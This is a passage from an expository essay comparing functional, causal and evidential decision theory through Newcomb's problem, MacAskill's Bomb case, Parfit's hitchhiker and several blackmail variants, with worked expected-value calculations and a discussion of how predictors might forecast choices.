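A small change in the predictor's rule changes this result. In Gibbard and Harper's version, he fills the box if he predicts that she will in fact take only that box. Under the best policy in the table, she would take only that box if it were full and both boxes if it were empty, so either prediction would come true. Meacham assumes that a stingy predictor would then leave the box empty. Against such a predictor, she does better with a policy of taking one box whatever she sees, although she gets nothing if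 he mistakenly leaves it empty.

Policies can matter when there are several agents. Suppose an agent and her exact copy are in rooms 1 and 2, and both win a prize if they press different buttons. If she is in room 1 and sets only F(room 1), she has to guess F(room 2) and may have no reason to prefer either button. If she instead chooses a policy, she can settle on "left in room 1, right in room 2". If her copy breaks ties in the same way, it will choose the same policy and they will both win.

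Meacham's cohesive decision theory also evaluates whole policies. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy she would have bound herself to at the outset. In the evidential version, she leaves the $1,000 when the boxes are transparent, which Meacham lists among the theory's counterintuitive consequences. Another concerns an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Going and not drinking is the policy with the highest value, so according to the theory she should go.

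Cohesive expected utility also takes account of what the agent has learned. Her initial degrees of belief determine which policy is best, and that policy specifies what she should do given her current beliefs. Several people asked Meacham why she should rely on her initial beliefs. He answers that if they assume a reasonable act maximises expected utility by her current beliefs, they are assuming the theory he rejects. If they are asking why anyone should believe his theory, he says it is justified to the extent that its recommendations are right. This second answer makes the theory vulnerable to any case in which its recommendation seems plainly wrong.

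Meacham also describes a version that uses the agent's current utilities and her best estimate of her initial beliefs. Neither version requires facts about which systems compute the same function, since a policy can be evidence about a prediction without those facts.

### Three arguments for leaving the $1,000

Most people think the agent should take both boxes when she can see that both are full. Kocurek says she would otherwise be giving up money. Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking only one box, based on commitment, the value of information and utility.

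The argument from commitment starts from the fact that causal and evidential decision theorists would both commit themselves to one-boxing if they had enough notice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to make a commitment, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had made it. An agent who can do this does not need foresight or have to give anything up to bind herself. Many students find similar reasoning natural. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem, few of the one-boxers reasoned like evidential decision theorists. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor put a million in it. After some discussion, many of them agreed that this also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes.

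An evidential decision theorist would commit herself at any time before she looked into the boxes, even if the predictor had already made his prediction. The argument is weaker against a causal decision theorist, who sees no point in committing after the prediction.

In the case of the threat-ignorer, Parfit also denies that an act must be rational because it was rational to commit to it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory which advises people to stop using it for future problems is not a strong candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that their theory gives this advice and see nothing irrational in it.

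The argument from the value of information relies on the economic principle that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. If the predictor foresees that she will choose without looking, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and can expect $990,000. If he foresees that she will look, she can expect only $11,000.

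Meacham describes another case, from Frank Arntzenius, in which information harms an evidential decision theorist. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Whichever he says, she bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet on them costs less. She can therefore expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

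These are serious problems for EDT, but they do not support FDT over CDT. A causal decision theorist will not pay for a blindfold once the predictor has left, because she takes both boxes either way. The economic principle also has limits, because the usual proof of it assumes that whether the agent looks makes no difference to what other people have already done. A predictor who forecasts her response to what she sees violates that assumption.

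Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument from utility makes the other two persuasive. Functional decision theorists almost always find a full box, while followers of CDT and EDT almost always find an empty one. They say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that the result depends on whom we compare. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. The same is true among people who see an empty box. Functional decision theorists do better only if the comparison also counts how likely each sort of person is to find a full box. MacAskill similarly argues that a parent who already knew what was in the boxes would hope that the daughter followed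 CDT. The argument from utility therefore supports leaving the $1,000 only if we may judge the choice by the agent's prospects before she looked.

### The bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb case, following the policy that looked best in advance does the agent much more harm. She faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. She can see a live bomb in Left, which will go off and burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

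A predictor, who died long ago, ran a simulation of her to find out which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted Right, and nothing there if he predicted Left. He errs only once in 10^24 cases. He wrote in a note that he had predicted she would take Right and so put the bomb in Left. She has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and will never again face a predicted choice, so she can't gain anything in future by showing what sort of person she is.

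According to CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100, but according to FDT, she should take Left. If her decision function outputs "Left" when she sees a bomb, the simulation almost certainly output "Left" too, in which case the predictor put no bomb in the box and she saves $100.

The sum is simple. Let L be the value in dollars that she places on not burning to death. A policy of taking Right costs her $100, almost without fail. A policy of taking Left costs her L in one case out of 10^24, and nothing otherwise. Judged in advance, Right is the better policy only if

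L ÷ 10^24 > $100,

so L must be more than $10^26. That is about a trillion times what the whole world economy produces in a year. People routinely accept far greater risks to save money. Someone who valued her life at $10 million would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of death to save $100.

This result depends on a detail that MacAskill's description leaves open. As one commenter on his essay pointed out, he does not say what the simulation saw. If it saw two boxes without a bomb, the prediction depends on what the agent would do in that situation, and not on what she would do after seeing a bomb. She can then take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one, and FDT agrees that she should. The theories disagree only if the predictor simulated her looking at a bomb. (She might then wonder whether she is the simulation herself.)

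### The objection that she knows she will burn

MacAskill thinks that FDT's advice in this case is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends, because the agent can see the bomb and knows she will burn to death if she takes Left. Under the principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain which state the world is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. Some people object that nobody should be completely certain of such things, but he replies that a similar principle would cover near certainty.

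Several commenters replied that Parfit's hitchhiker violates Guaranteed Payoffs when she pays. She is already in the city, she knows the driver can't take back the ride, and she can choose between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore say that paying is a mistake. MacAskill can accept this, because he thinks it may be best to be the sort of person who pays even though the act of paying is wrong.

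Demski's main reply is that the agent who burns is like a gambler who has lost a very good bet. The odds were a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and losing does not show that the bet was unwise. Another commenter, who had edited Soares and Levinstein's paper, compared MacAskill's objection to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that later crashed.

The comparison with the plane is not quite fair, since the passengers boarded before they knew about the crash, while the agent still has to choose and can save herself for $100. A functional decision theorist will answer that the choice she is making now is also the one the predictor simulated, so she can't save herself here without also choosing to pay the $100 in almost every other case. But this doesn't help an agent who cares only about what happens to her from now on.

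The same commenter gives an example without tiny probabilities or a horrible death. A reliable predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. If she wins, he owes her $2, but he will pay only if he predicts that she would have paid him had she lost. If she loses, she owes him $1 and can simply refuse to pay. She loses. Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to keep her dollar. But if she is predictably someone who refuses, he would not have paid her if she had won, so the bet was worth nothing to her. To someone who pays, it was worth

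0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

Here it is much less obvious that FDT gives bad advice. Another commenter thought the bomb makes MacAskill's case hard to judge fairly, because people react badly to tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and suggested replacing it with a $1,000 fine. An agent following FDT would still take Left, knowingly losing $1,000 to avoid paying $100. A critic of FDT would still consider this a mistake, but it is no stranger than declining $1,000 that sits beside a visible million.

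### Judging a choice from before or after the observation

Both sides can agree on what will happen to the agent in each case. They can also agree that, before she looked, she had every reason to want to be someone who would take Left. They disagree about which probabilities she should use once she has seen the bomb. Demski judges her choice by the probabilities the problem specifies before she observes anything, while MacAskill judges it by what she knows when she acts. Guaranteed Payoffs assumes MacAskill's standpoint and the lost-bet comparison assumes Demski's, so neither can settle the dispute.

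Game theorists describe this choice of standpoint by drawing a problem as a tree that branches at each chance event and each decision. One method is to look for the plan with the highest expected value from the root of the tree. In the Bomb case, that plan includes taking Left. The other method is to require each part of the plan to be best from the point where it begins, so the agent must take Right once she sees the bomb. Demski notes that the first method doesn't require supposing that a function has a different output.

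*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* separates the question of how choices before and after an observation should be related from the question of what an agent should suppose when she considers an act. FDT differs from CDT on both. An agent could accept FDT's view that a prediction depends on the output of her decision function but still condition on everything she sees. She would cooperate with her twin and leave the $1,000 in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. She would take both boxes when they are transparent, and pay the $100 in the Bomb case. The Bomb case therefore gives her no reason to doubt that her choice and her twin's depend on the same function.

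*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay from July 2026, tries to keep FDT's practical advice while making it less counterintuitive. It treats following the earlier plan as something like cooperation with one's past self, instead of as a requirement of decision theory. A commenter objects that this concedes too much, because it would mean that people should force their future selves to be irrational. The commenter does not want to accept that until someone has ruled out a more elegant account of rationality.

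An agent who conditions on everything she sees avoids the bomb. But unless she can bind herself, she can't honestly promise to pay Parfit's driver, so he leaves her to die in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares would count that death as a worse failure than a one in 10^24 chance of burning. MacAskill would answer that her problem is the kind of person she is, and that once she reaches the city she still has no reason to pay.

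## Blackmail

A blackmailer targets people who will pay, so potential victims do better if he can predict that they will refuse. The opposite is true in Parfit's hitchhiker case, where the driver rescues people who will pay him afterwards and a traveller does better if he can predict that she will pay.

### Mechanical blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised the case that Yudkowsky and Soares later called mechanical blackmail. In the later version, a blackmailer has written a program that will publish information incriminating both himself and the agent, doing $1,000,000 of damage to each of them. Once he starts the program, it sends her a letter, and only a $1,000 payment from her within 24 hours can stop it. Even the blackmailer can't call it off. He wants the $1,000 but not the exposure, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she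 will pay. Suppose for now that he predicts perfectly and she receives the letter. Should she pay?

A causal decision theorist pays. The program is already running and paying will cause it to stop, so she can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist also pays, because she knows from the letter that the program is running, and given that, learning that she had paid would be much better news than learning that she had refused. The blackmailer can predict this, so he knows it is safe to threaten them. Before he made his prediction, either would have spent money on a way to bind herself to refuse.

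A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, even after receiving the letter. Under FDT's rule for observations, she chooses F(letter), her response to the letter, and this choice also affects whether the letter comes. If F(letter) is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", he predicts this and doesn't start the program, so she loses nothing. She can receive a letter only if his predictions are sometimes wrong.

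### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Let *e* be the chance that he wrongly expects a refuser to pay, and suppose that he always threatens people who would pay. The expected losses are

refuse: *e* × $1,000,000

pay: $1,000.

These are equal when *e* is 0.001, so FDT recommends refusing if the error rate is below 0.1% and paying if it is above. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% rate, at which refusing costs $900 on average. They then say she should pay if the rate is 0.011%. This must be a slip, since refusing would cost only $110 at that rate. They need a rate above 0.1%, such as 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

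A blackmailer can also err by sparing someone who would have paid. Let *a* be the chance that a payer receives a letter and *b* the chance that a refuser does. If he demands D and threatens damage of L, FDT recommends refusing when

b × L < a × D, or b/a < D/L.

Suppose the blackmailer is right about 99% of payers and 99% of refusers, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Refusing then costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average, and paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. So a functional decision theorist pays, just as a causal decision theorist does. The two theories disagree about mechanical blackmail only if the blackmailer is right more than about 99.9% of the time, whereas in Newcomb's problem a predictor who is right 50.05% of the time is enough. The blackmailer has to be more accurate because his mistakes cost a refuser $1,000,000, while she saves only $1,000 when he is right.

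The size of the demand therefore matters a great deal. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the agent is an AI system that trades stocks, and a researcher threatens to release a virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. If the damage is exactly $150 million, D/L is 2/3, and FDT recommends refusing when the researcher is right more than 60% of the time.

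The formula also implies that a functional decision theorist would pay at most L × b/a. Against a 99% accurate blackmailer who threatens $1,000,000 of damage, this is about $10,100. A causal decision theorist would pay anything up to the full million. So FDT can greatly reduce what a fairly accurate blackmailer can get from an agent, though it does not protect her from all blackmail.

### Blackmail that began before the commitment

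A causal decision theorist might hope to get the same protection by committing herself in time. Soares and Fallenstein test this with a variation they call retro blackmail. The researcher already has a copy of the AI system's original code, which he will use to predict what the system would do. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself to refuse to pay.

Under CDT, the system should not rewrite itself. The researcher is studying the old code, and nothing the system does now will change how that code behaves. If he is going to release the virus, a system that has rewritten itself will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a system certain that the threat was coming might even pay $49 million to avoid the change. The researcher can foresee all this from the code, so he releases the virus.

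An agent who rewrote her decision procedure at noon faced the same problem with the eleven o'clock predictor. In retro blackmail, though, the system could rewrite itself before anyone has made a prediction, and it still declines to. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that would lead the system to reason that the researcher's analysis of its old code will reach the same conclusion about rewriting as the system is reaching now. It would then rewrite itself, and the researcher would have no reason to release the virus.

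### The termite letter

In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, EDT recommends paying and both CDT and FDT recommend refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares's version concerns a woman who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy but honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

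- the house has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter explains this rule. The case is called XOR blackmail, after the logician's "exclusive or". If the predictor is infallible, her losses are as follows.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
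| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

If the letter arrives, an evidential decision theorist reasons that she must be in the top right cell if she pays and the bottom left if she refuses. Paying is better news by $999,000, so she pays. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. She had none, and the predictor wrote to her because he knew she would pay.

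The tickle defence, which helps EDT with the smoking lesion, does not help it here. Even if the householder knows her own mind perfectly, her response is still correlated with the state of her house once she has the letter, because of how the predictor chooses whom to write to. Payers and refusers have termites equally often, but among people who receive the letter, every refuser has termites and no payer does.

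An evidential decision theorist could point to this last fact as showing that, of the people in her position, those who pay are far better off, though their houses were sound before the letter came. A day earlier, she would have preferred to be a refuser, because without the letter, being someone who would pay is no evidence about termites. An evidential version of Meacham's theory therefore also recommends refusing, since it follows the policy that looked best at the outset.

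A causal decision theorist refuses to pay because paying can't affect whether she has termites. If *p* is her probability of termites after reading the letter, her expected loss is *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she pays and *p* × $1,000,000 if she refuses.

A functional decision theorist refuses because the output of her decision function affects when the letter comes but not whether there are termites. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. Her expected losses are

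pay: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

refuse: t × $1,000,000.

A payer therefore loses an extra $1,000 times the chance that she has no termites, which is $900 if *t* is 0.1. Soares and Levinstein get a difference of exactly $1,000 because their sum also charges a payer who has termites, even though the predictor would never write to her and she would have nothing to pay. This doesn't affect their conclusion. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the threat is a scandal that has a 0.4% chance of being real and would cost an AI investor $150 million. The researcher asks for $100 million. On average, the scandal costs the investor $600,000, and being willing to pay costs it another $99.6 million.

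The two reasons for refusing imply different answers to what would have happened if a refuser with termites had paid. A causal decision theorist says that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. The letter would then have been false, even though the predictor is infallible. A functional decision theorist says that the letter would never have come. Soares explains this view in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where FDT was developed. He says that the predictor's accuracy leaves only one row of the table possible, and the agent determines which. If she chooses the top row, she is spending $1,000 to make sure that letters come only when there are no termites.

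In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail because the predictor did not put the termites there and threatens nothing. For anyone who refuses to pay, the letter is a free and reliable warning to call an exterminator.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that the case supports Lewis's complaint that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", but they prefer an example without an exotic predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin in secret and will torture him if it landed tails. He goes through two rounds in a cell, with his memory erased after each. In each round a light flashes red or green, with a 90% chance of red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, and he is sure that he always makes the same choice.

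He now sees red. If he does not pay, the chance of torture is 90%. If he pays, he may see red in both rounds, in which case the second light adds no information and the chance is still 90%. Or he may see green and then red, which cancel out and leave a chance of 50%. He can't tell which, so his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%, and under EDT he pays for this better news. Under both CDT and FDT he keeps his dollar, because the coin has already landed. The example doesn't need a predictor, but it relies on a disputed view about how people should reason when they don't know which round they are in.

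### Ruin for a dollar

The termite letter favours FDT over EDT but gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT. Schwarz thinks ordinary blackmail gives a strong reason to prefer CDT. Suppose a man has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay, and that FDT's advice to refuse is insane.

Schwarz adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a follower of FDT might really receive such a demand. He also specifies that the victim is certain he will never be in a similar situation again. The victim therefore can't refuse in order to build a reputation or discourage later demands, which are the reasons most people would give for standing up to a blackmailer.

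FDT recommends refusing because someone who refuses would probably never have received the demand. Schwarz questions the relevance of this, since the man has already received it: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He can choose only between losing a dollar and losing everything. Schwarz also finds it odd to credit refusal with this benefit, because the good outcomes that FDT counts in favour of refusing are ones in which no demand arrives and nobody refuses anything.

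One commenter replied that Schwarz had misdescribed FDT, which recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that this depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but answered that at some level of reliability short of perfection, FDT recommends refusing to pay even $1. Both claims follow from the formula above. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only if refusers receive demands less than a millionth as often as payers do. No real blackmailer has been that accurate, so in practice FDT would recommend paying the $1.

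But Schwarz's objection is about what the agent should do if she does meet a blackmailer. She replies as she did in the Bomb case. She thinks refusing is the better bet, because if her reasoning leads her to pay, she loses $1 almost every time she could be a target, whereas if it leads her to refuse, she faces less than a one in a million chance of ruin.

This reply is harder to accept once she has the letter. If she is a refuser, any letter she receives comes from a blackmailer who has misjudged her, so she knows that refusing this time will only ruin her. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. They say that she should still refuse, because being the kind of agent who decides this way is advantageous.

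Another defender of FDT, quoted by one of Schwarz's readers, argues that the victim might exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, and probably does if he would refuse to pay. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The defender's argument has some force if the blackmailer predicts by running a simulation so detailed that the simulated victim has experiences. If the blackmailer instead predicts from the victim's character and past behaviour, the argument fails because there is no simulated victim he could be.

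Schwarz admits that he can't prove his verdict from premises that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept, and says that they can't prove theirs either. His example still shows how much someone who cares only about his own future would have to give up to follow FDT. It also leaves out the ordinary motives for refusing, so people's willingness to defy a blackmailer in real life doesn't support FDT.

### Pride and revenge

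Schwarz agrees that people who are known to resist blackmail tend to do better, and that evolution might have favoured them. He thinks CDT can explain this if people care about more than their own losses. In his example, Stormy threatens to reveal Donald's indiscretion, which would also expose her as a blackmailer. If Donald is proud enough to prefer ruining them both to giving in, then refusing has the best effects by his own standards, so it is the right choice according to CDT. Stormy can see this and leaves him alone. MacIntosh made a similar proposal for the leader who wanted to deter a nuclear attack.

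In mechanical blackmail, pride justifies refusing only if it is very strong. Paying costs the victim $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so the satisfaction of refusing must be worth more than $999,000. If the demand were only $1, the satisfaction would have to be worth more than $999,999.

Pride is also an unreliable way to protect the victim's other interests, because it does not depend on the blackmailer's accuracy. A functional decision theorist starts paying when the blackmailer's error rate rises above 0.1%, because refusing no longer deters him often enough. A proud causal decision theorist keeps refusing, since her satisfaction does not depend on how the blackmailer chose her. She makes no mistake by her own standards, but she will be exposed more often than an agent who takes his accuracy into account.

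Different problems require different preferences. In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose that each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If the other stays silent, their combined sentence is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is now the dominant option, so a causal decision theorist stays silent. She does so out of sympathy, which would not help her against a blackmailer.

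Neither preference gets her the million in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz says his agent would still take both boxes, transparent or not, and thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise. One commenter objected that changing what agents want gives up the distinction between goals and the strategies for reaching them. A decision theory is supposed to identify the best way to pursue given goals, and the selfish victim's goal was to lose as little as possible.

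Schwarz is answering a different question, about how to design an agent who will do well in a world like ours. His answer is good, and it weakens the argument that people must reject CDT to resist blackmail. It doesn't settle what a victim without pride should do, and Schwarz doesn't claim that it does, though he thinks such a victim should pay.

### Threats that ignore the victim

FDT's reasons for refusing all assume that the threat depends on what the victim would do. Soares and Levinstein describe a predictor who fills Newcomb's boxes according to the agent's eye colour. The agent's decision function doesn't influence that prediction, so under FDT she takes both boxes. By the same reasoning, if a blackmailer threatens everyone in the telephone directory without considering who would pay, a functional decision theorist should pay him. Payers and refusers receive the letter equally often,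 so *b*/*a* is 1, and refusing makes sense only if he demands more than the damage he threatens. Parfit's threat-ignorer was in a similar position when his companion, in a momentary lapse, threatened him.

A victim usually won't know which sort of blackmailer she faces. Suppose a fraction *u* of blackmailers threaten everyone and the rest predict perfectly. Refusing costs *u* × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she should pay if more than one blackmailer in a thousand is indiscriminate. If she can tell from the letter which sort he is, she can pay the indiscriminate ones and refuse the others, but the predictors then have a reason to pose as indiscriminate.

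Blackmailers may even have a reason to become indiscriminate. A functional decision theorist pays up to L × b/a, so a blackmailer can get more from her if he gives less weight to whether his victims will pay. Suppose he stops predicting what individuals will do because he has foreseen that followers of FDT pay blackmailers who make no such predictions. His indiscriminate threats then depend on her decision function, because he would have had no reason to change his methods if its output were to refuse those blackmailers too. So she needs to know both whether he ignores her disposition and why.

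### When both sides are committed

In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer's rule is given as part of the decision problem. He threatens only people he expects to pay, and the victim knows this when she chooses her response. Suppose instead that the blackmailer and the victim each choose a rule by predicting the other.

| | He threatens only those he expects to pay | He threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
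| She pays | She loses $1,000, he gains $1,000 | She loses $1,000, he gains $1,000 |
| She refuses | Nobody loses anything | Each loses $1,000,000 |

She does best to refuse if his rule is to threaten only people who would pay, and to pay if his rule is to threaten everyone. He has no reason to threaten everyone if she will refuse, and loses nothing by doing so if she will pay. Two combinations are therefore stable: she refuses and he makes no threat, or he threatens everyone and she pays. Each wants to fix their own policy and have the other adapt to it. If both succeed in fixing their policies, he makes the threat, she refuses, and they both lose $1,000,000.

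Committing first doesn't help here as it does in an ordinary conflict, where the other side has to respond to a visible commitment. Subjunctive dependence doesn't depend on the order of events, and a victim who would give in to whoever commits first gives a blackmailer a reason to commit early. She may therefore want to refuse him even if he committed years ago. He can reason the same way about her refusal.

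FDT gives a definite answer once the problem specifies how the blackmailer's policy and the victim's depend on each other. If his depends on hers and he predicts well enough, she should refuse. If his would be the same whatever she did, she should pay. When each depends on the other, she can't work out what would follow from refusing until she knows how he would respond, which depends on how he expects her to respond to him. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which agents choose whole policies, doesn't settle this case either, because both stable combinations consist of whole policies.

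## How the prediction is made, and whether it matters

In the blackmail cases, Yudkowsky and Soares say how accurate the blackmailer is but not how he makes his predictions. The method matters to a functional decision theorist, and also to a causal decision theorist who suspects that the predictor has simulated her.

| What the predictor uses | Does his forecast subjunctively depend on her decision function? | EDT | CDT | FDT |
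|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about groups she belongs to | Usually not | One box, unless she knows what he predicts for her group | Both boxes | Usually both boxes |
| Signs of her disposition | Only if her reasoning produced the signs, or he works out from them what she will conclude | One box, unless she can see the same signs | Both boxes | Depends on how he uses the signs |
| A simulation of her reasoning | Yes | One box | Both boxes, or one if she thinks she may be the simulation | One box |

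### A predictor who relies on groups

Neal wants to replace the mysterious predictor with one who could exist today. This predictor needs only groups that differ in how often their members take one box, just as groups differ in most other habits. Suppose that 80% of people belong to group A, where 5% would take one box, and 20% belong to group B, where 55% would. If the predictor always predicts two-boxing for A and one-boxing for B, he will be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, he has to predict one-boxing for a random 13.9% of people in A as well as for everyone in B. He is then right about 77% of each.

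The predictor has to deceive some people to learn how often each group takes one box. Answers to a hypothetical question may not match what people do with real money, so he puts a sample of people in front of real boxes and fakes evidence of his accuracy. If their choices show that he couldn't achieve the accuracy he claimed, he claims a lower figure to new people, until he finds one he can achieve. After that he can tell participants the truth.

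A 1992 experiment suggests that people's choices in Newcomb's problem could be predicted from their answers to earlier questions. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice this way, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, and only about a dollar was at stake. But Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on others. Still, EDT and CDT disagree at any accuracy above 50.05%, and Neal uses 70% in most of his calculations.

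### What the agent knows about herself

Even if the predictor is right about 70% of people, an agent may have reason to think he is more reliable, or less reliable, in her case. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, she takes both boxes, and the opaque one is empty. Philosophers who favour one-boxing wrote the story, and they seem to be mocking her. But she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so before choosing she could work out that the opaque box was empty. Taking only that box would not have been evidence that it held a million, so even according to EDT she should have taken both.

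Neal therefore adds the condition that nothing the agent knows, including how her deliberation is going, may change her probability that the prediction is right, given her choice. He finds that, for a predictor with an accuracy of 0.7, this holds exactly if she doesn't know which group she is in. If she knows her group but has no idea how its members tend to choose, it still holds exactly when there are two groups of equal size. But if one group contains 80% of people, her probability should be about 0.72 if she is in the larger group and 0.63 if she is in the smaller.

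Private knowledge has similar effects. She may know that she has read Nozick's article, or that she got a headache while deliberating, and the predictor may know neither. If 80% of people have such a trait, her probability should be about 0.73 if she has it and 0.56 if she doesn't. It is harder to say what she should think if she comes up with an argument for two-boxing that seems new to her, since she may doubt that a predictor who knows only her group allowed for it. The predictor can reduce this problem by not revealing which groups he uses.

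EDT and CDT can disagree even when this condition fails and the agent has a good deal of private knowledge. In one of Neal's examples, the agent expects different behaviour from the two groups. Her probability that the prediction is right is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.287 if she takes both. EDT values one-boxing at $769,000 and two-boxing at 0.713 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $714,000, so it still recommends one-boxing, contrary to CDT.

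### The case for taking both boxes

Neal argues for two-boxing by way of an impersonal version of the problem. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. If most people would take one box, he fills every opaque box, and otherwise he fills none. The agent knows that the share of one-boxers is either 70% or 30% and thinks these equally likely. If she regards herself as typical, her choice is evidence about the majority:

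P(full | one box) = (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

Likewise, if she takes both boxes, she should be 70% confident that the opaque one is empty. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $700,000 and two-boxing is worth $301,000, so she takes one box. But one-boxers can't argue here that two-boxers end up poorer, because everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more.

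Neal says much the same about a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers who know little about each other. EDT tells each to cooperate if her own choice is even slight evidence about the other's. Her choice will be such evidence unless she already knows the choices of about a thousand similar people. Neal thinks both should defect, since neither woman's choice is a prediction about the other in particular.

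Neal thinks the agent should still take both boxes when the predictor uses several groups and so can make different predictions for different people. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. The predictor may be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. He is right 80% of the time, and the agent has only a vague idea why. Neal thinks that if she learned exactly which causes linked her choice to the prediction, it would be clear that she should take both boxes, just as someone who knows whether she has the lesion should smoke. Since this holds whatever the causes are, she should take both boxes even without knowing them. Neal suspects people find this harder to see than in the smoking case because there are too many possible causes to picture.

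Ahmed rejects the inference from what an agent should choose when she knows the causes to what she should choose when she doesn't. Her choice is evidence about what is in the box only until she learns the causes. He thinks these are different problems and that she may rationally choose differently in them.

Neal answers by asking whether she should pay for the information. Suppose that, after the prediction, she unexpectedly gets the chance to buy a $500 genetic test that will reveal what is in the box. She would take both boxes whatever it showed, so paying looks foolish. Neal thinks that EDT nevertheless favours paying in cases like this. That is true if she is already nearly certain that she will take one box. With an 80% accurate predictor, she then thinks the box is 80% likely to be full, so taking the test and then both boxes is worth

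0.8 × $1,001,000 + 0.2 × $1,000 − $500 = $800,500,

compared with $800,000 for taking one box straight away. If she starts out undecided and thinks a full box only 50% likely, the same plan is worth $500,500, and EDT tells her to skip the test and take one box. (Both sums assume that buying the test is not itself evidence about the box.) So Neal's reply works against some evidential decision theorists but not all of them.

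### Does FDT take one box often enough?

FDT seems to agree with Neal about predictors who rely on groups, and MacAskill treats this as an objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The predictor might know only where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or he might have painted the clear box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave it behind. The predictor isn't running anything like her decision function in either case, so FDT appears to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting a choice are like this. He adds that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

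Demski replied that it is not so clear anyone should take one box against such crude methods. Neal's argument supports him, because it makes two-boxing look sensible in these cases without relying on FDT. But Demski's reply is awkward for anyone who accepted FDT because one-boxers get rich. Against a predictor who is 70% accurate, one-boxers are still more than twice as likely as two-boxers to find the million.

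Demski also suggested that a group statistic might partly depend on the agent's reasoning. Suppose the agent is a Scot who takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If her reasoning had led to one-boxing, the reasoning of those other Scots might have too. That might not change enough choices to alter the forecast, but a functional decision theorist gives up $1,000 by taking one box, so she should do it if this raises the chance of a full box by more than one in a thousand. Neal's predictor gets his statistics by watching people think about this problem, and some of them may have reasoned as she does. FDT's advice in this case is therefore less certain than MacAskill suggests.

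### Reading signs of a disposition

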